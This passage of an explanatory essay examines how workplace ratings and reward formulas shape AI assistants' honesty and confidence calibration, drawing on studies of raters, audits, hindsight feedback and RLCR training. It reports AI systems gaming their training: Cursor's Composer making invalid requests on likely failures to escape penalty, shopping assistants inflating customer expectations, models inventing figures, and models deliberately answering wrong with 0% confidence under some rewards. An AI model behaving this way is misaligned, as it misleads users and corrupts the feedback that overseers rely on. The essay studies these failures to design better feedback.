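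Composer also learned to exploit missing feedback. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. An office assistant trained on ratings could similarly learn to answer vaguely if vague answers were rated less often than specific ones, though this is speculation.

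Microsoft's programmers are one workforce whose behavior definitely trains a model. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, makes the coding assistant Copilot. GitHub reported, when announcing a change to its rules, that it had trained on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot and that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. It planned to train on its own employees' interactions too. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it also began using data from individual Copilot plans in April 2026 unless users opted out. It continued to exclude data from its business plans.

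For the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub relied less directly on users' approval. It first trained the model on recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, then used an AI grader to reward good suggestions. Users still influenced the final choice of model, because GitHub compared candidates partly by how often people accepted or hid their suggestions. It tested nearly thirty candidates in one summer and released none.

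Code is a favorable case because users usually notice within minutes when a program doesn't run. An invented renewal rate on a slide looks just like a real one, even after the meeting. Cursor's results are therefore better evidence of how quickly workplace feedback can change a model than of whether feedback on written reports would make a model honest. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, which would make each organization's standards matter more.

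### Experts with a meeting at three

Where rating depends on knowledge, people at work should often do better than crowdworkers, who judge answers online for strangers. The person who runs a company's customer database could tell without looking anything up whether a question about the data has an answer, which is the check Backus and Little recommend. A crowdworker who has never heard of the company can only compare how the two answers read.

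But the person who runs the database isn't the one who asked. People mostly ask an assistant questions because they don't know the answers, so an employee who rates a reply is often an expert in her job but ignorant about the point at issue. The manager knows a lot about Portugal but doesn't know its renewal rate. Professionals whom a developer hires to judge work in their own field have an advantage here over ordinary office users.

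Deadlines make office users worse at judging answers that admit doubt. A manager with a board meeting at three o'clock can finish a slide with "82%" but not with "I don't have that figure," even if the second answer is honest. A crowdworker comparing the same two answers has no slide to finish. In the payoff formula, a deadline lowers *h*, the credit for admitting ignorance. If *h* fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the earlier example, someone would have to check 30% of answers instead of 23% to remove the advantage of guessing.

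A wrong answer at work often harms people other than the one who rated it. If the board closes the Lisbon office because of a wrong figure, the people who worked there lose far more than the manager who clicked thumbs-up, so he has less reason to check the figure than someone the mistake would hurt. Crowdworkers aren't hurt by the mistakes they miss either, but they may have written instructions on how to treat doubt, as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did. An office user has only a thumb icon and relies on what the office has taught him about good answers.

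Errors may also surface only after a model has been trained on the original rating. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. If the company discovers the error in the Portuguese figure 90 days after the rating, a model updated at that pace would have gone through about 430 versions. In the shopping experiments, rewarding the assistant only after simulated customers had seen how their purchases turned out made it more honest, but an office rating usually records a first impression.

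Even an error that someone catches may not count against the assistant. In 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, Reimann and Schilke found that people trusted others less when they disclosed using AI (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). An analyst who took her 82% from an assistant therefore has a reason to present the figure as her own. When it proves wrong, her manager will blame her, and he can't correct the assistant's rating because he doesn't know she used it.

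### When an answer is already on the screen

To mark down an invented figure, a rater must first notice that nobody knows the real one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people largely stop noticing when AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people tried to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

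In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers it had generated earlier. The difference grew, with people declining 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it. In the later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

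| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
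| Study 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have gotten right, as well as filling blanks. People also became more confident. In Study 2, where they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the average without stakes rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

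Having money at stake helped somewhat in Study 3. People with stakes consulted the AI on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for people without, and they declined to answer more often and got more answers right. They still declined far less than they should have. Because gains and losses were equal, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If the accuracy figures are shares of all six questions, people with stakes would have lost an average of about 3 cents each without AI and about 36 cents with it.

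Participants in these experiments answered trivia questions and didn't rate the AI, so any conclusion about ratings is an inference. Marcoccia and colleagues also counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer, so the figures can't show whether people with AI expressed more or less doubt. They deliberately used a model that was nearly always wrong, so their results don't mean that using AI generally cuts people's accuracy to a third. It also remains untested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right.

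For a question with no available answer, though, a setup in which every confident answer is unfounded is roughly realistic. Before he asks, the manager knows that he doesn't know the Portuguese renewal rate. Once he sees "82%" on his screen, he may think he does, and he will have no reason to mark the answer down. An office user with a thumb icon sees only one answer, whereas a hired rater who compares two may have some doubt about the invented figure after seeing "I don't have that figure" next to it.

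Participants relied on the AI less when their own money was at risk, which also suggests that office users with more at stake would rate its output more carefully. An accountant who has to sign a report should be warier of an invented figure than a colleague who only forwards it, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not test accountants or stakes larger than a few cents.

### A test of whether the employer matters

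All of this is about people at work in general. None of the rater studies described so far grouped raters by what their employers reward, so it is still a guess that people from organizations that reward bluffing rate answers differently.

The guess could easily be wrong. Someone who has spent years at a company where confident people get promoted might come to value confident answers. But she might also have watched colleagues make up numbers and learned to distrust any figure without a source. An employee at a company where everyone is scrupulous might accept an unsourced "82%" without question, because people there check their numbers before sharing them.

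A study could settle the question by recruiting people in the same occupations from many companies and finding out how each company treats bluffing. Researchers could ask employees in confidence what happens to people who say "I don't know" in meetings, and could compare promotions with forecasting records where companies keep them. Everyone would then rate the same pairs of answers to questions about an imaginary company. For questions with no available answer, one response would invent a figure and the other would honestly say that none exists. A randomly chosen group of raters would also get documents they could use to check the answers.

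The study would have to be large. Suppose raters from ordinary companies choose the invented figure 55% of the time and those from bluffing companies 60%. Training could amplify this small gap into a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,500 ratings per group if every rating were independent. But colleagues tend to judge alike. With 50 ratings from each company and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' ratings, each group would need about 5,300 ratings, from 106 companies.

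Even a clear gap might not be caused by employers, since people who like confident answers may choose to work at companies that reward confidence. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign people to temporary teams for a few weeks, pay some teams bonuses for firm answers and others for well-calibrated ones, and then have them all rate the same pairs of answers. They would then train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings. If the copies invented figures equally often, raters in general would share the preference for confident answers, and changing how companies promote people would not fix it.

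## Collecting workplace feedback that does not punish honest doubt

A company can improve its ratings without waiting for that experiment. A thumbs-up on "82%" is hard to interpret because the manager may have clicked it for the figure's accuracy, its usefulness or just how quickly it arrived. A better process has five steps, some backed by stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
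|---|---|---|
| Ask separate questions about each answer | Studies of people rating AI text | Raters' time |
| Have the assistant state probabilities or ranges | Research on advice and forecasting, plus tests of models' stated confidence | Almost nothing |
| Send a random sample to independent checkers | Survey statistics, tried out in simulations on AI answers | Checkers' time |
| Rate again once people know the outcome | Training experiments with simulated outcomes; for real outcomes, forecasting | Record-keeping and delay |
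| Keep ratings out of staff appraisals | An argument about accountability, with no experiment on AI ratings behind it | Harder follow-up with raters |

None of these studies tested all five steps together in a company.

### Four questions in place of a thumb

The manager can tell immediately whether an answer was useful, but often can't tell whether it was right. The company should therefore put separate questions to people who can answer them. Here is how the form might look for two replies about the Portuguese renewal rate, with invented ratings.

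| Question | Who answers it | "82% renewed" | "I don't have that figure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it right? | A checker, or the manager once he knows the outcome | Can't tell | Yes |
| Was it useful? (1–5) | The manager | 5 | 2 |
| How sure did it sound? (0–100%) | Any reader | 95% | Not applicable |
| Could anyone have answered from the material available? | Whoever runs the customer database | No | No |

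Only the last row shows that the 82% has no basis. The manager still finds the reply containing it far more useful, so the honest reply could score lower if the company averaged everything into one score. The company would do better to count a specific figure as an error if the reply states it as fact and the answer in the last row is "no."

Raters also need a "can't tell" option. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends offering one and not penalizing raters for choosing it, because people who have to pick an answer may record judgments they don't hold.

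For the third question, raters say how sure the answer sounded, rather than whether its confidence was justified. They can't judge the latter from a single answer, because even when 80% confidence is justified, one in five such answers should be wrong. The company can later compare how sure answers sounded with how often they proved right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used a similar question. Judging from the phrasing alone, people rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how confident the model sounded that its answer was correct, and they rated the quality of the language separately.

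Asking about factual errors separately from overall quality helps less than one would hope. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark AI answers for ten kinds of error and another group give the same answers an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, which is a good reason not to rely on one score. But tone also affected the factual error ratings when the researchers told the models to write assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' own careful check of a sample found fewer.

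So raters can punish doubt even on a yes-or-no question about facts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgments. Specialists in essay grading call this the halo effect, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also measures it in AI graders. Precise instructions, examples and training may reduce it. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, revised its instructions after pilot rounds and raised unanimous agreement about correctness from 61% to 75% of cases. But raters who agree can still be wrong, so the company should leave the first question to people who have looked up the answer.

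Software can help with the fourth question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines material as sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer to the question. Documents that give Spain's renewal rate but not Portugal's are insufficient for a question about Portugal's. A rater can judge sufficiency without knowing the true answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, judged it with 93% accuracy on 115 hard cases, so a company could have a model label the documents behind every answer and have people review a few of the labels.

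A "no" means that the answer went beyond the material and that the assistant should have said so. The answer may still be correct. With insufficient material, the leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered correctly 35–62% of the time, sometimes because incomplete material helped.

Answering four questions takes longer than clicking once, so busy people will skip them. The company could show the form for only one answer in twenty, chosen at random.

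### Putting a number on doubt

The assistant should write "80% likely" or "between 70% and 90%" rather than "I'm not sure." Gaertig and Simmons found that people tend to accept numerical uncertainty better than self-doubt. Checkers can also compare numbers with outcomes, which they can't do with "I'm not sure." If the assistant gives ranges, the company should also record how wide they are, because the assistant could avoid ever being wrong by answering "between 0% and 100%."

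At first, nobody should take stated confidence numbers at face value. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that models were usually more accurate when they said they were more confident, but the numbers were often far off. On a set of questions that included images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Even Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on a text-only test, overstated its accuracy on this set by 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

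Raters should know about such gaps and about what the assistant can look up. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's preferences depended on how capable they believed an AI was, and simple priming changed those preferences. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but if the car is a mediocre driver, training it on that preference could be disastrous. Likewise, a manager who believes the assistant can see every company record may take "I don't have that figure" for laziness. Stating on the feedback form which records the assistant can see might prevent this, though nobody in the experiment rated honest doubt.

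### An audit of 1,000 answers

People who didn't ask the question should check a random sample of answers. They don't need an answer to finish their own work, and they can search the records before they see the assistant's figure. Searching first should protect them from the effect that Marcoccia and colleagues found, where seeing an AI's answer makes people stop noticing that they don't know. The checkers also need a rule for figures that nobody has ever collected, and the simplest is to count any such figure the assistant gives as an error.

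Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence. The checkers draw 100 at random and find that 68 are right. If 80% were accurate, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate) would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. The result is 12 points short, which is three standard errors. A sample this bad or worse would come up only about 0.3% of the time if the assistant were really right 80% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

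The true rate for the 1,000 answers is probably between 59% and 77%. An estimated 288 of the 900 unchecked answers are wrong, rather than the 180 users would expect, so the company should check any that fed into important decisions. Until the next audit, it can show users "about 68%" wherever the assistant says 80%. If the company wants the assistant to answer directly only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, as in OpenAI's example of a confidence threshold, these answers no longer qualify.

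The rating form can then help show where the assistant is overconfident. Suppose the assistant's documents were sufficient for 70 of the 100 questions, and it got 56 of those right. For the other 30, it got 12 right. Its 80% confidence was accurate when it had the material, but it was right only 40% of the time when it didn't. The company could leave the assistant's confidence unchanged on questions its documents cover and have it say that it lacks the data on the rest. The company should check more answers from the second group before relying on the 40% figure, since the standard error on 30 answers is about 9 percentage points.

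If each check takes 15 minutes, the audit takes 25 hours. The experts in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison, and at that pace the audit would take more than 100 hours. Halving the standard error would take four times as many checks.

Stated confidence can make the checks go further, even when it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues sort answers into groups by confidence, sample randomly within each group, and compute

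accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × accuracy found in its sample).

Suppose the assistant gave 900 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%. Checkers look at 50 from each group and find 40 right in the first and 20 in the second. Pooling the checks gives an accuracy of 60%, which is too low because half the checks went to a tenth of the answers. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. In simulations on 8,000 exam questions, 200 checks estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a typical error of 2.46 points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, compared with 4.56 points when every group got the same number.

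Replacing the checkers with an AI judge saves less than one might expect. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%, of its answers. The company can correct this figure with

accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted),

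which gives (0.86 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or 80%. But people have to check answers to find out how often the judge makes each mistake. By Choi and colleagues' formula, this judge would require about 2.3 times as many human checks as auditing the assistant directly to the same precision, although it decides correctly 86% of the time. In their experiments, an AI judge reduced the number of human checks in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge on the text questions, and in none on the questions with images.

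AI judges may be more useful alongside random human checks than in place of them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method in which people check 5–15% of cases and AI judges' ratings reduce the number of human checks needed. The results stayed statistically valid even when the judges were biased or tended to make the same mistakes, because validity depends on the random human checks. The method also lets a company look at the results as they come in and stop early. In an ordinary audit, a company that stops as soon as the figures look bad can mistake bad luck for a bad assistant.

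### Checking the raters

Some raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, had rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In that exchange, a user said hello and the chatbot returned the greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to test whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. In that dataset, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority's verdict. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests, but their appendix gives a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped the label for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using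 only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine both comparisons.

Even 11.3% is a lot for a change only in who does the rating, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better. The more consistent raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering made the labels stricter as well as less noisy. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary overall. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater who paid more attention to severity than to theme could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

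A simpler check is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. A reliable estimate of a person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats, or 300 to 400 ratings if 5% of items are repeated. Hired checkers will rate that many, but a manager who rates two answers a week would need about three years to reach 300.

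Raters can also be consistent without being accurate. A rater who always prefers the more confident answer will pass every repeat test. To catch this, the company could show raters the same facts at two different times, once in a confident tone and once in a doubtful one, and see whether they judge the accuracy differently. Ghafouri and colleagues propose similar pairs that differ in wording, though not for this purpose.

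### Rating again once people know the outcome

Some mistakes come to light only after someone has acted on an answer. The fullest test of waiting for the outcome before rating an answer is *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the study behind the shopping assistants that admitted when a product lacked a feature. Real outcomes take time and can hurt people, so the researchers simulated them with a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B.

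1. A simulated customer who needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, talks to the assistants of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The large model works out what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have an 8K screen.
3. The simulated customer, now knowing this, chooses which shop gave better service.
4. The researchers train a smaller model on these choices.

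If customers rate the conversation immediately, an assistant can earn a better rating by raising their expectations. This is harder if they rate it after seeing the outcome, because sales talk can't change what kind of screen a television has. The outcomes can be simulated, even imperfectly, as long as the simulation's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said. When the small assistant model also simulated the outcomes, training still led to purchases that served customers fairly well.

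They measured this with a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,438 would score 0.77. After training on immediate ratings, one small model got a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases averaged −0.71. After training with hindsight, its satisfaction rating was 0.41 and purchases averaged 0.18.

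The researchers then had 200 people each shop with help from one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the service right after the conversation, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product had what they needed.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
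| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a company that collects thumbs. Judged by first impressions, the two assistants were equally good.

*RLHS* also includes a proof of how long a rater needs to wait. Suppose the rater sees *N* steps of what happens after a conversation, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Everything after that can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

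γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 9 points with no hindsight to 0.05 points after 50 steps. A company therefore only has to wait until the remaining consequences are too small to matter.

People who judge an answer in hindsight can still miss what the assistant left out. When a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, a model trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for $950 and didn't mention the other two, one of which was also suitable and cost $770. The customer was content because customers learned only about the product they bought. An office assistant could similarly say "I don't have that figure" when the figure was in its files, and nobody would find out from the outcome. The question about whether the material was sufficient would reveal the mistake.

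A simulation also can't supply the missing Portuguese figure, because the simulating model would have to invent it. For such questions the company has to use real records, or only check whether anyone could trace the 82% to a source. The evidence that real outcomes help comes from weather forecasters, who learn the outcomes much sooner than most offices would. Simulation avoids the wait but takes computing time. Producing the training data took the researchers more than two days, and the 70B model required four graphics processors.

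### Ratings that can't count against the rater

Suppose the manager showed the board the "82%" figure and later learns that the assistant invented it. If his boss can see his ratings, marking the answer wrong means admitting that he gave the board a false figure. He may also stay quiet because, as noted earlier, people trust colleagues less for disclosing that they used AI. The company should therefore promise that ratings of the assistant won't affect anyone's appraisal, pay or promotion, and send the ratings to a team outside the rater's chain of command.

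Complete anonymity would undermine the other steps, because someone has to ask the manager again once the outcome is known, and repeat checks require linking a person's ratings. A code that only the feedback team can match to a name would allow both. The team could show managers results only for large groups, since in a team of three everyone would guess who complained.

This protects honest ratings but doesn't make people accountable for careless ones. Checkers could be held accountable for following the procedure, such as recording where they looked, without targets for speed or for how many errors they find. An error target gives them a reason to mark doubtful cases wrong, and a speed target gives them a reason to skip the hard cases.

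### How the process can fail

Checkers may replace answers that are hard to check with easier ones. In the worked audit, the assistant gave the right answer about 80% of the time when its documents were sufficient. If the checkers had replaced the other 30 cases with more of this kind, they would have found about 80 right answers in 100 and concluded that the assistant was perfectly calibrated. The company can prevent this by choosing the final sample before anyone starts and counting "couldn't check" as an outcome. If the checkers had managed only the 70 easier cases and found 56 right, they should report that between 56% and 86% of the sample was right.

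Often nobody records how an answer turned out. When an answer goes into a decision, the company can store it with its stated confidence and a date for checking the outcome. Waiting for complaints isn't enough, since invented figures often go unnoticed. Users' replies in the chat provide feedback sooner. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes how a follow-up message, such as a correction, can show what was wrong with an answer even if nobody rated it. But many reactions are ambiguous. The scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) exclude silence, sarcasm, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort rather than the result. By that standard, the manager's pasting "82%" into a slide without comment would not count as approval.

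Raters who hear that the company values honest doubt may start rewarding any hedge, and the assistant may learn to hedge whether or not it has reason to doubt. Joren and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a small model to account for insufficient material. It abstained more often but gave fewer correct answers. An assistant can be calibrated without distinguishing its doubtful answers from its reliable ones, so the company should also check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right more often than those given with 50%, and whether the assistant still answers directly when the material is sufficient.

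Finally, checkers may not be allowed to see some answers, such as those about salaries or lawsuits. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers are confidential, and the checkers find that 68% of a random sample of the other 700 are right. Choi and colleagues show how to set limits when some results are unknown. Overall accuracy would be 47.6% (0.7 × 68%) if all 300 confidential answers were wrong, and 77.6% if all were right. Even the best case is below 80%, before allowing for sampling error. The company could narrow this range by having people who already have access check a random sample of the confidential answers and report only how many were right.

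## Training a model to state its real confidence

A company can use an audit to learn how far to trust its assistant's "80% likely." A developer can also train the assistant on the checkers' verdicts to make that 80% more accurate. Each checked answer has the model's stated confidence, *q*, and a verdict, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer needs a formula that turns this pair into a reward, and a poorly chosen formula can reward exaggeration or even deliberate mistakes.

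### Why the honest number scores best

The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty is the squared gap between *q* and the verdict. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² the rest of the time, which averages

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Multiplying this out gives *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*, which is the same as

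(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model can't reduce the second part by changing *q*. The first part is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction, so stating the true chance gives the lowest average penalty. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If *p* is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating either 100% or 20%.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the gap between a model's confidence and the verdict without squaring it. At *p* = 0.6, that penalty averages 0.48 for a confidence of 60% but only 0.40 for 100%. It would push a model to state 100% confidence in every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

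### Adding a point for being right

A model trained on the Brier penalty alone can easily avoid it by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that had already learned to answer questions and trained it with only this penalty. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its calibration was perfect.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for each right answer:

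reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)².

At *p* = 0.6, stating 60% now earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. In general, a model that states its real confidence earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. An answer that is 60% likely to be right therefore earns 0.36, one that is 30% likely earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. The model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating how likely it is to be right.

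RLCR's reward is closely related to OpenAI's proposed tests, in which the penalty for an error rises with an announced confidence threshold *t*. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) that averaging such tests over many thresholds produces a reward that a model maximizes, on average, by stating its real confidence. RLCR's reward is the average that gives a test with threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*). A model that states 60% confidence gets the weighted average score it would have earned by answering on every test with a threshold below 60% and abstaining on the rest.

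Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, which put the model in roughly the position of an assistant asked about Portuguese renewals. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level.

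The table compares RLCR with other ways of training the same model. "Ranking" is how often the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance would give 50%.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Ranking | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 54% | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 50% | 53.9% | 46 |
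| Correctness only, with a second model to rate the answers | 63.0% | 7 | 66% | 53.9% | 24 |
| Correctness, with half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 31 | 61% | 54% | 35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% | 56.2% | 21 |

Training for correctness alone left the model's confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR corrected much of this problem and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its doubts first reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34, whereas the RLCR model's error was 9 even without the analysis.

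The gains varied, however. On mathematics, the second model that rated answers matched RLCR's calibration error of 10 points and ranked answers better, but this method requires running two large models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR cut the error on HotpotQA only from 36 points to 23. The HotpotQA test questions in the table came with both paragraphs, so the 3-point error doesn't show how well calibrated the model was when the facts were missing.

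Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training reduces a model's capability. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, say that methods like RLCR carry a severe "capability tax," and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports that existing calibration methods lower accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems that Tan and colleagues used, the RLCR reward lowered a small model's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points, depending on difficulty. Together with the loss of about a point on HotpotQA, this suggests that the training does reduce accuracy, but sometimes only slightly.

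### When the model fails on purpose

Doubling the Brier penalty would encourage a model to give up on hard questions. If the model honestly reports its probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. It could earn 0 instead by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Tan and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 63.2% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 20.3% to 9.6% on hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of math problems but barely changed on another. The formula therefore shows when a model has an incentive to fail, but not whether it will learn to. Some models trained with such rewards answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A company that tracked only calibration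 error could miss the problem, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same weakness. Its penalty has no upper limit, so one point for a right answer can't always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues had a model guess which of five outcomes would come next after seeing up to five earlier ones. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

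Declining to give a figure is the right response to the question about Portugal, provided the model explains why. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. Which it learns depends on the grading. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that nobody collected the figure. If graders count "We don't track renewals by country" as a right answer when it is true, saying so earns 0.95², or about 0.90, on average. If they mark every response without a figure as wrong, a true explanation earns nothing, even with a stated confidence of 0%. The assistant would earn the same by inventing a figure of 82% and stating 0% confidence in it.

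For questions that a model answers from retrieved documents, *CalibraRL* (2026) gives abstentions a separate reward that depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. A developer can therefore reward abstaining more on questions the model keeps getting wrong than on questions it can answer.

### Calibrated and useless

A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping users see which answers are more likely to be wrong. Ana, the calibrated forecaster from the first table, said 80% for five forecasts and 60% for the other five. Suppose a third forecaster, Cleo, makes the same predictions but says 70% every time. She is right seven times in ten, so she is as well calibrated as Ana. A manager who can check only half the forecasts would know to check the five that Ana put at 60%, but would have no basis for choosing among Cleo's.

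Cleo's forecasts lack sharpness, which is how far stated confidences spread from the average toward 0% and 100%. The Brier score takes sharpness into account. The average penalty is 0.20 for Ana, 0.21 for Cleo, and 0.25 for Ben, who said 90% every time. Ana's penalty is only 0.01 lower than Cleo's because her two confidence levels are close together. A forecaster who said 100% for the seven right predictions and 0% for the three wrong ones would have no penalty.

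*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidence in long answers, found something close to Cleo's behavior. When the researchers simply asked a small Llama model how confident it was about statements on a range of subjects, its calibration error was only 6 points. But the correlation between its confidence and the statements' accuracy was 0.09, so its stated confidence hardly helped anyone find the mistakes. After training, one version had about the same calibration error, 5 points, but a correlation of 0.60.

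Damani and colleagues' charts show that the model trained with RLCR used the full range of confidence, with many answers between 40% and 80%, while the model trained only on correctness put almost everything above 90%. Comparisons of assistants should include this spread, the calibration error, and the share of questions each assistant declined. An assistant that answers only the easiest tenth of questions can be accurate, sharp and calibrated on those but still be little help at work.

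### From numbers to words

People at work mostly read sentences, so some researchers have trained models to convey confidence through wording. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early example, trains a model on how a listener would react to its answers.

1. A small model gives ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions.
2. A second model plays a listener who doesn't know the answer. Software blanks out the answer itself, so the listener has to accept or reject it mostly by how confident the rest sounds.
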